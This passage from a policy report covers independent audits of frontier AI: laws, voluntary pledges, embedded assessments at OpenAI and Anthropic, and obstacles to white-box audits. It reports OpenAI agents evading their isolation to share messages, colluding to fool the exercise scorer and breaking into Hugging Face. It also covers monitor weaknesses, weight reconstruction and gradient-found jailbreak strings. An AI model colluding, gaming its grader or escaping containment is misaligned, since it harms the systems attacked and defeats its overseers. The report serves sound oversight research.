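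There is no federal equivalent to Illinois's independent audit requirement. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* quotes a statement by Representative Lori Trahan, who said of the most powerful AI systems, "No independent auditors verify their safety claims." Illinois lets developers comply with a designated federal regime instead of its own if the federal regime requires independent audits that are at least as strict.

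So far, the federal government has a one-page accord, which President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising industry self-regulation, with a vague reference to future laws.

The Free Press Journal's *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes the pact's four layers. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment". An internal team is to check that the monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" is to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended, and an independent committee of the board is to receive the reports. As in Illinois, the external assessment is an audit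 of the company's controls, but it also covers training and models already in use. This brings the accord closer than any of the state laws to what METR and Apollo Research want. But the clause on external assessment doesn't specify a frequency or level of access, so one brief visit could arguably satisfy it.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, a commentary in Fortune, complains that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Under its terms, a firm could help design a company's safety controls and then be paid to judge them. Desai heads Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would presumably gain business if accreditation became the norm, but the gap is real. Desai proposes minimum qualifications for assessors, transparent methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on the quality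 of the work, with accreditation only "where appropriate". A firm could meet rules on independence and still not know how to find a hidden behaviour in a model. Desai accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

Desai also mentions a new commercial service that combines an established security examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Customers can evidently already buy repeated testing after release, though no legislature requires it yet. No statute enforces the chief executives' pledges to host embedded evaluators either.

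### Audits of the product

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated tool to screen job candidates unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. A tool that stays in use therefore needs a new audit every year. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, using the same ratio as the four-fifths rule, and the employer publishes a summary.

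Unlike that rule, the law sets no passing score. An employer can keep using a tool after an audit shows that it selects one group at half the rate of another, though the employer may then face a discrimination claim under other laws. An employer who skips the audit can be fined up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

Few employers seem to have published audit reports. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked the websites of 391 employers and found reports from 18, under 5%. The other 373 may not have broken the law, because it applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do, so outsiders can't tell which employers are exempt and which are ignoring the law.

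A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that New York City's consumer department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The yearly audit requirement achieved little when companies decided whether it applied to them, fines were trivial and the regulator mostly waited for complaints. More frequent audits of AI could fail under the same conditions. Illinois avoids the first problem because its law uses revenue and computing power to determine which companies it covers, and both are fairly easy to establish.

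The EU's AI Act is stricter about the same kind of product. It classes hiring tools as "high-risk", along with many systems for education, credit and biometric identification. Before selling one, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Providers do this themselves for hiring and most other stand-alone uses, but some biometric systems must be assessed by a *notified body*, an outside organisation that a government has approved to do these checks. AI inside a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through that product's usual approval process.

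The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The package came into force on 27 July, days before the deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

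Once the duties apply, a *substantial modification* will require a new assessment. The Act defines this as a change after sale that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A company that states in its original file that it will retrain a hiring model every month, within set limits, can therefore do so without a new assessment each time. This exception for planned changes reduces paperwork for regulators, but after two years the weights in use may be ones that no assessor has examined.

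Most systems already on the market when the duties begin are subject to them only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Some of these systems will never have been audited, so the argument for leaving an unchanged system alone after a good first audit does not apply to them.

After sale, the provider has to monitor the system by collecting and analysing data on its performance for as long as people use it, and report serious incidents to the authorities. Where a notified body is involved, it periodically audits the provider's quality management and may run further tests on the system. Its certificates expire after at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, which is a very long time compared with how quickly customers change models, by Cawley's figures.

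The Act provides for white-box inspection in an annex on notified bodies. A notified body can make a reasoned request for access to the trained model, including its parameters, only after it has exhausted other reasonable means of checking conformity. National authorities can obtain a system's source code under similar conditions. These provisions could apply to a system already in use, for example when a substantial modification requires it to be reassessed. But when a provider assesses its own hiring tool, no notified body is involved that could request access.

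### Testing models before release

Government testing in the United States is voluntary. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that lets federal agencies vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release (Associated Press, in Newsday, 2026). Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft specified 90 days. A month is enough for a serious set of capability tests. On Brundage and colleagues' scale, a month fits the lowest level of assurance, which is mostly black-box.

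Outsiders can't easily establish how closely the agencies examine a model, because the framework behind the order is confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the administration in September to publish it. The secrecy weakens the tests as a form of audit, since customers can't know whether a model met a standard, or which one. Some of the agencies' detailed results probably should stay secret, because a list of the questions that a model answered about nerve agents would help people seeking to make such weapons, but that doesn't justify concealing the rules of the process.

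In August 2024, the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology announced agreements giving its AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after public release. The announcement included no promise of access to weights, and the agreements let the institute and each company decide what to test and when.

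The UK's AI Security Institute also relies on companies agreeing to have their models tested. It has tested many leading models before release, but it has no statutory power to demand access to a model or block its release. A company could release a model despite the institute's findings, though it would risk being refused help or publicly criticised later.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further than either. It is formally voluntary, but the AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, and following the Code is the easiest way to show that they do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused.

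Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as Charnock and colleagues quote it. A developer is exempt if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second exception is a sensible response to the shortage of evaluators, but it also means a developer can skip the main safeguard because of that shortage.

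Under the Code, evaluation teams must also get the access they need for their tests, which can include activations, gradients and a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Developers may consider the security risks when giving outsiders this access. This is the strongest support for white-box testing before release in any of these documents, though the Code's phrase "as appropriate" leaves developers a lot of discretion.

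Under the Code, evaluation continues after release. Signatories run lighter tests at set points during a model's life, such as after a given amount of training or when more people get access. After release, they must give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They don't have to provide access to weights or activations, and access through an interface is enough.

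A signatory also has to update its risk report to the Commission when something undermines the original conclusions. Triggers can include new training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, or a material improvement in evaluation methods, even if the model hasn't changed. For the most capable models, an update is due at least every six months unless the model's abilities and surroundings are unchanged and no such trigger has occurred. This is close to the argument that an inspection should be repeated only when there is something new to learn from it. The developer still makes the first judgement about whether anything has changed.

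### The Commission's power to look inside

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models through its AI Office. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office can do this either when a developer hasn't supplied enough information to judge whether it is complying with the Act, or when the Office wants to investigate systemic risks. The Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts.

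*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules on access. It came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The European Commission may request access to source code, model weights and the computers that run the model. Evaluators may be allowed to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it, and their access can include "all levels of access granted to employees". This covers all of what Casper and colleagues define as white-box access and much of what they call outside-the-box access.

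The Commission can also require a developer to stop logging what the evaluators do, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. This makes it harder for the developer to prepare its next model for the same tests.

A developer faces heavier penalties in the EU than in Illinois. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, based on a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the law.

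The regulation sets no timetable for examining models and doesn't oblige the Commission to examine any, before or after release. A developer that answers every letter convincingly might never receive a visit. The Commission can reopen a closed case if a model's systemic risks change significantly, but it would first have to find out about the change.

Finding suitable experts may also be difficult. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI would presumably count. The regulation doesn't automatically disqualify experts with such contracts, and it would be hard to staff a white-box evaluation entirely with experts who had never worked with a developer.

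The Digital Omnibus gives the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same provider develops both, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). One regulator can therefore examine a model together with the filters, tools and instructions around it. This may prove as useful as the right to inspect the model's weights, because many of the changes described earlier happened outside the weights.

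It is less clear whether these powers reach a model that causes harm while its developer is still testing it, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, but it doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's models were in a test but ended up in a real company's systems, so a developer could cite the exemption and a regulator could cite the exception to it. The Act seems to define real-world testing as a planned trial of a system in its intended use, which is a poor description of an accidental break-in. But it would be odd if a developer could escape the Act because it had failed to contain its own test.

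The exemption also ends when a model goes on the market, so the answer may depend on whether the model was already on sale during the test. If the exemption does cover such break-ins, the Commission could demand the weights of a model in public use but would have had no authority over the same model a month earlier, when it could already break into other companies' computers.

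## What access outside auditors have been given so far

AI companies have mostly given outside auditors access voluntarily, one engagement at a time. Until 2026, auditors rarely saw more than a model's outputs.

### Testing through an interface

OpenAI gave outsiders early checkpoints of GPT-4 to test before it released the model in March 2023, and has expanded this work since. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes an arrangement in which an outside team uses its own methods to assess a particular ability. The team can publish its findings after OpenAI has reviewed the text for confidential material. The tests of GPT-5 in 2025 covered hacking, deception, long unsupervised tasks and the planning of laboratory work. Charnock and colleagues note that some evaluators working through an API have had a version of a model with fewer safeguards than the public one.

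Some outside teams had less than a week with a model before its release, and others had more than 20 working days. For o3, OpenAI gave assessors early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). By comparing them, assessors could at least see whether a worrying result had become stronger or weaker late in training.

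GPT-4o was an exception in its timing. According to the *GPT-4o system card*, METR and Apollo Research assessed the model in 2024, after OpenAI had released its text output to the public. METR built a simple agent on the model and gave it a series of long tasks. This was quite an early outside assessment of a leading model after release, but it was black-box.

In early 2026, Anthropic also gave METR nonpublic documents, including an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, a model it had released the same month. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. With this outside-the-box access, METR could judge Anthropic's argument, but mostly from evidence that Anthropic had collected.

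### Three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026, METR carried out the first embedded assessment at a leading AI developer. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. METR has published an account of the exercise.

That is a good result for three weeks of one person's work. But the assessment concerned internal deployment and covered only some of Anthropic's monitors, so we don't know how many similar weaknesses the others had.

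### Six days at OpenAI

The next embedded assessment followed an attack on Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was running. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, many of which were unintentionally impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages. They worked together on ways to fool the program that scored the exercises, and about 700 joined the attack, apparently to look for clues about how the scoring worked.

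About 95% of the agents ran a model that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could also use, but OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally restrict hacking.

Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher went to OpenAI on 29 July for what both sides expected to be a two-day visit. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days, and the extra time gave them more evidence. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion, so they couldn't tell from these how many agents had found the message board and stayed out of the attack. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the board, which brought the total to about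 1,300 after accounting for overlap. The investigators also learned on that visit that a word they had taken for the name of a project phase was the name of an agent.

METR estimates that the final collection held a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the board. The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and could ask for more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. METR accepted no payment for the work, though OpenAI provided free API credits. The investigators used about $400,000 worth because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens and they needed copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. They therefore relied on a model that had taken part in the attack for their account of it. They did not catch it lying, but write that they are not confident they would have noticed.

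They couldn't query the main model either. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, which was a reasonable safety measure.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions in advance, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal anything. OpenAI proposed one of the seven, which was whether the exercises had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. It also limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training as early as May, so the investigators could not examine how this began.

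The investigators published their findings on 26 August. Their report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's own is 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI limited the published report to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, whereas the investigators' private report to the company had more than a hundred. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators state that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

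In a footnote to the report, METR writes that it was aware its work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter asking OpenAI, among other things, whether it had restricted any information for the audit.

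### A released model on sealed hardware

In a smaller experiment that August, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested a public model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI ran the test inside a *secure enclave*, a sealed area of a computer. AVERI and Google each approved the code that would run there. The test questions and the model's weights then entered the enclave in encrypted form, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

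Google couldn't see the questions or adjust the model to them, and AVERI couldn't see the weights. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private questions about harmful content. Both evaluations were black-box tests, since nobody inspected the weights even though they were in the enclave.

### The September pledges

Public alarm over the Hugging Face attack led companies to promise outside evaluators more access. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would give them permanent access (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" the same day. According to Charnock and colleagues, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for the idea.

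Three days earlier, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) had reported that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British government's institute for testing. The pledges let companies choose who scrutinized them, and a company can sincerely want outside scrutiny and still prefer to make that choice itself.

### OpenAI's four pilots

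On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. All four can publish findings after OpenAI has removed confidential information, but the agreements differ in most other respects.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might covertly undermine oversight, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and staff | Two public reports |
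| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software | Mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Public findings |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with their written reasoning, selected tests and old transcripts | Public report, on released models only |

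METR's agreement covers a single training run, but METR can set its own priorities and decide which experiments to try. It can look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed, which is the main reason to bring in an outsider. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to another METR assessment of its monitors, of a kind METR proposed in October.

Goodfire's arrangement is the only one of the four that centres on a model's internals. It also resembles an audit the least, because OpenAI's researchers are its main audience and will use the findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's researchers may well find something important, but people outside OpenAI will have less reason to treat a favourable result as independent.

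Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has been the most explicit about the limits of its access. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December and that their access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI pays for the computing but doesn't pay Transluce, and it has to approve each person Transluce sends. If Transluce asks for more access during the pilot, OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The two organisations intend to do a more complete assessment in early 2027.

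The restriction on publication is more serious. Transluce will study at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but it is allowed to publish results only about models that OpenAI has released. If the internal model turned out to deceive its users far more often than the public ones, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would learn this, because it will receive the complete findings, but readers of the published report would not.

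### Redactions and conversations with staff

Under Apollo Research's terms, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI can't object to a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. A reader might therefore see a conclusion without the evidence for it, but would at least know that Apollo had removed something.

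The rules on conversations with employees are stricter. Apollo can publish information from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week in October. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and the monitoring records were unavailable to check the claim, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and that this limited its conclusions.

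OpenAI has to pre-approve the employees with whom Apollo can talk freely. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wanted to raise a concern quietly would probably hesitate. There is a fair reason for such rules, since employees can be mistaken or repeat gossip, and a company shouldn't have to answer for every casual remark. But the company can also use them to keep a true and embarrassing account out of the report.

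Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their investigation, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Korbak may not be neutral, since OpenAI had fired him and two other safety employees by early October, but he knows better than most what outside investigators need.

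OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards and that it expects to deepen its relationships with outside assessors over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, wrote that the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

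### The dispute over Apollo Research's access

By early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, was complaining publicly that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had earlier said that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, but it had gone ahead anyway, with six people due to work at OpenAI for four months.

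OpenAI has described the access more broadly. It said the pilot would provide Apollo with models, training records, monitoring information, computing resources and help from staff.

The two descriptions can be reconciled, because OpenAI lists the kinds of material that Apollo can see, while Meinke's complaint is about how much of OpenAI's work that material covers. The terms announced in November are consistent with both, because they provide for "selected" models and "relevant" training data, and OpenAI decides what to select.

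If Meinke is right, the restriction would prevent Apollo from checking most of its four claims about subversion. From part of one model's training, Apollo could learn something about the rewards in that part, but not what OpenAI's agents had done at work over the past year. EconoTimes reports that researchers at Nightingale think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

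The pilot has months left to run, and OpenAI could still widen the access. Apollo Research had insisted that the pilot's terms let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, the public might have learned of the restriction only from the final reports, if at all.

### Anthropic since its pledge

Six days after Amodei's announcement, Anthropic named Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic pays for the work, though Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

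On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, and is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up its development of new models. According to NPR, that report prompted concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself.

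On the evidence so far, Anthropic has kept closer to its promise than OpenAI has. But "employee-like" access is a vague standard, because employees have different levels of access. An alignment researcher may be able to read a model's activations and fine-tune a copy, while someone in the legal department can do neither. Charnock and colleagues propose giving evaluators the same access as senior alignment researchers or the employees who do similar risk assessments. If Anthropic applies that standard, METR may already have white-box access to its models.

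### Which audits were white-box, and which covered released systems

The table counts OpenAI's many tests before release as a single engagement.

| Engagement | Access to the model's internals | Released system |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of OpenAI's models before release, from 2023 | No, typically black-box | No |
| METR and Apollo Research on GPT-4o, 2024 | No, black-box | Yes |
| METR on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report, 2026 | No, documents | Yes |
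| METR on Anthropic's monitoring, March 2026 | No, monitoring systems | No |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | No, transcripts and interviews | About 5% of the agents |
| AVERI on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | No, black-box | Yes |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Possible | Possible |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Possible | In part |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Yes | No, training runs |
| METR at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Possible, through sampled checkpoints | No, a training run |
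| Transluce at OpenAI | No, but written reasoning | In part |

Of these eleven engagements, only Goodfire's clearly involves looking inside a model, and even that may not be full white-box access if it excludes gradients and fine-tuning. Three engagements concerned a released system, and another three partly concern one. None clearly involved white-box access to a released system.

Either of two current engagements could become the first outside white-box audit of a deployed model. Apollo Research's agreement includes some public models, and METR's access at Anthropic may extend to the weights of models that customers use. The closest to such an audit so far is Transluce's pilot, in which outsiders will read the raw reasoning of released models and can publish what they find, although reading text that a model writes is not a white-box method.

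## Why white-box audits after release are rare

Auditors have methods for examining the internals of a released model, and its weights no longer change from day to day as they do in training. But a developer that invites such an audit risks leaks, lawsuits and bad publicity, and no standard defines the result it would get in return. Some of these obstacles affect audits before release just as much, while others appear only once a model has users.

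### Leaks

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. Charnock and colleagues warn that an attacker who took over an evaluator's access might steal the weights, remove safety controls or insert a backdoor. They add that the danger may be greatest with interfaces that expose a model's internals. This could happen even if the evaluator is honest, since stolen credentials are one of the most common ways into an organisation's systems and leaked access keys can stay valid for months.

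Keeping the weights file on the developer's computers isn't complete protection. Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor may be able to reconstruct weights from other data, such as the products of weights and activations. Let a be the list of activations entering one layer, W the layer's weights and y the result of combining them:

y = Wa

Suppose one number in a layer's output, y, is the sum of two activations multiplied by unknown weights w₁ and w₂. When the activations are 1 and 1, the auditor sees a result of 8, and when they are 1 and 2, the result is 13. So w₁ + w₂ = 8 and w₁ + 2w₂ = 13, which means w₂ is 5 and w₁ is 3. For a layer with 10,000 inputs, the auditor would need at least 10,000 sufficiently different sets of activations to find the weights. The model produces a new set for every token it reads, so one long document might supply enough. Rounding errors would make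 this harder, but an auditor who could export the numbers entering and leaving every layer might rebuild much of the model.

Casper and colleagues think that sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to pose much risk. Limiting how much data an auditor can export may therefore protect a developer better than banning the sharing of weights. An auditor limited to ten gigabytes could export at most 0.5% of a two-terabyte model, or 2% if the weights were compressed to a quarter of their size. Ten gigabytes would still hold probe scores for more than two billion tokens.

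Casper and colleagues also describe an arrangement in which auditors get complete access to a mock version of the model and use it to write tests, which the developer then runs on the real one. This would work well for a planned experiment, such as fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples, but badly for an investigation in which each test depends on the result of the last. The sealed hardware in AVERI's test of a Google model also protects the auditor's secrets. Google DeepMind staff, quoted by MINT Research, expect this protection to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments.

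Auditors who need more freedom can work in a secure room at the developer's offices. Charnock and colleagues recommend company-managed devices, logs of everything the evaluators do, access limited to what the task requires, and checks on any material they take away. Lawyers in patent disputes already read the other side's source code on secured computers, without taking copies. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, but each state must approve the individual inspectors, partly to protect industrial secrets. Letting AI developers veto individual auditors would make sense for security, but a developer could also use the veto to keep out an auditor known to be persistent.

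Auditors also remember what they have seen, so a waiting period before they can join a competitor would protect secrets as well as independence. Certain senior American bank examiners must wait one year before taking paid work at a bank they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators under strong enough restrictions might pose less risk than the developer's own staff, who may be able to move straight to a rival.

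These precautions seem adequate for a developer that wants the audit, but they protect the findings less well. If an auditor uses gradients to find a string of gibberish that gets a released model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, anyone who learns the string can use it immediately. The auditor would have to delay publication until the developer had a fix, as security researchers often do with software flaws.

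### Lawsuits and lost revenue

When an auditor finds a fault before release, the developer loses time, but the same finding after release may force it to withdraw a product that customers are paying for. People whom the product has harmed can also use the audit report as evidence, and the report shows that the company knew about the fault by a certain date.

A confidentiality agreement may not keep an audit report out of court. Charnock and colleagues cite Capital One, an American bank that suffered a large data breach in 2019. A federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's forensic report on the breach. The bank had argued that the report was protected because it was prepared for litigation, but the court concluded that the bank would have commissioned a similar report anyway. By that reasoning, a routine yearly audit would be even harder to protect.

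Voluntary audits penalise the companies that agree to them. Suppose two developers sell models with the same hidden fault, and only one invites an auditor, who finds it. That developer may face bad headlines and a lawsuit, while its rival can truthfully say it knows of no problem. Charnock and colleagues worry that this could discourage developers from taking part, or lead them to offer shallower access.

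Some proposed remedies are modest. The developer could check a draft for factual errors and publish a reply, and evaluators could tell the developer if anyone demanded their records, so that it could ask a court to protect them. Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. This might persuade more developers to take part, but the public would then see mostly favourable reports. Announcing each audit when it starts would at least show how many were never published. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will have to bear much of the legal and reputational risk, since an audit that couldn't embarrass anyone would give little assurance.

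A better remedy is to make audits compulsory for every large developer, or valuable enough to justify the risk. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems, and to settle which AI risks insurance covers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026. Under the bill, licensed outside organisations would assess the largest developers every six months. A rival could no longer avoid scrutiny by declining to volunteer, and the assessments would continue after a model's release. But such a law would also have to specify how much access the assessors get, or developers could comply with black-box tests alone.

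Another federal proposal, a discussion draft from June 2026, would protect assessors from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That would help a small nonprofit that fears being sued over a harsh report, but the developer would still be liable for its product. This seems right, because if an audit protected the developer too, companies would have reason to seek the most lenient auditor.

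### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

Birhane and colleagues describe a dilemma that predates the current companies' pledges. The company being audited often chooses and pays the auditors it contracts. Auditors without a contract are freer to choose what they audit, but they struggle to get information and are vulnerable to retaliation. Once a model is on sale, outsiders can run black-box tests without permission. White-box auditors of a closed model still need the developer's permission, so they have more reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

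*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Developers did 68% of the evaluations themselves, and outsiders did the other 166 or so. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly across developers, and some were funded by developers they were helping to evaluate. The figures include only what the organisations disclosed, so there may be other financial ties.

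An auditor that takes no money from developers can still depend on them. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations from employees of the leading ones. Part of its income comes from a small contract with the European AI Office. But it uses significant amounts of free computing credit in its evaluations, research and engineering. If a developer stopped supplying that credit after a harsh report, METR would have to find another way to pay for some of its work.

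Working alongside a developer's staff also makes evaluators socially dependent on them. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, who calls embedding evaluators alongside staff "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Kalkar and colleagues write that evaluators and developers' staff often belong to the same professional circles and think about AI risks in similar ways. An evaluator may therefore miss the same problems as the staff, even when acting honestly.

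Auditors also need help from employees, who have careers to protect. Tomek Korbak, METR's contact during the Hugging Face investigation, said OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI said that the three employees it dismissed had repeatedly broken its rules on handling information, and did not link the firings to METR. In a joint letter, the three wrote that they feared the company would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access. The public can't tell who is right, but the case may make other employees hesitate to show auditors embarrassing logs.

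Kalkar and colleagues propose placing a fund between the people who pay for an evaluation and the people who do it, barring evaluators from selling advice to the companies they assess, and letting an independent authority make binding decisions when a company refuses access. Minimum conditions that the AI Evaluator Forum proposed in 2025 address some of the same issues, including pay that depends on results and when evaluators should step aside, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). The fund and the independent authority would remove much of the direct pressure on auditors, but they don't yet exist for AI audits and wouldn't stop evaluators from becoming friends with a company's staff.

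Auditors can already counter excessive secrecy by publishing their opinion of it. Anthropic made five redactions in the public version of its report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) examined the hidden passages. METR agreed that publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. It also noted that one passage labelled as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Readers learned whether the redactions were reasonable without seeing the hidden text. The same check could work for a white-box audit if the auditor sees everything and can publish its judgement.

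### People, computers and time

Axios reported in July 2026 that some testers were getting days with a model before release, down from weeks. Several testers often shared one connection with a usage cap. Auditors have no launch date to meet after release, but by then they are usually busy with the next model.

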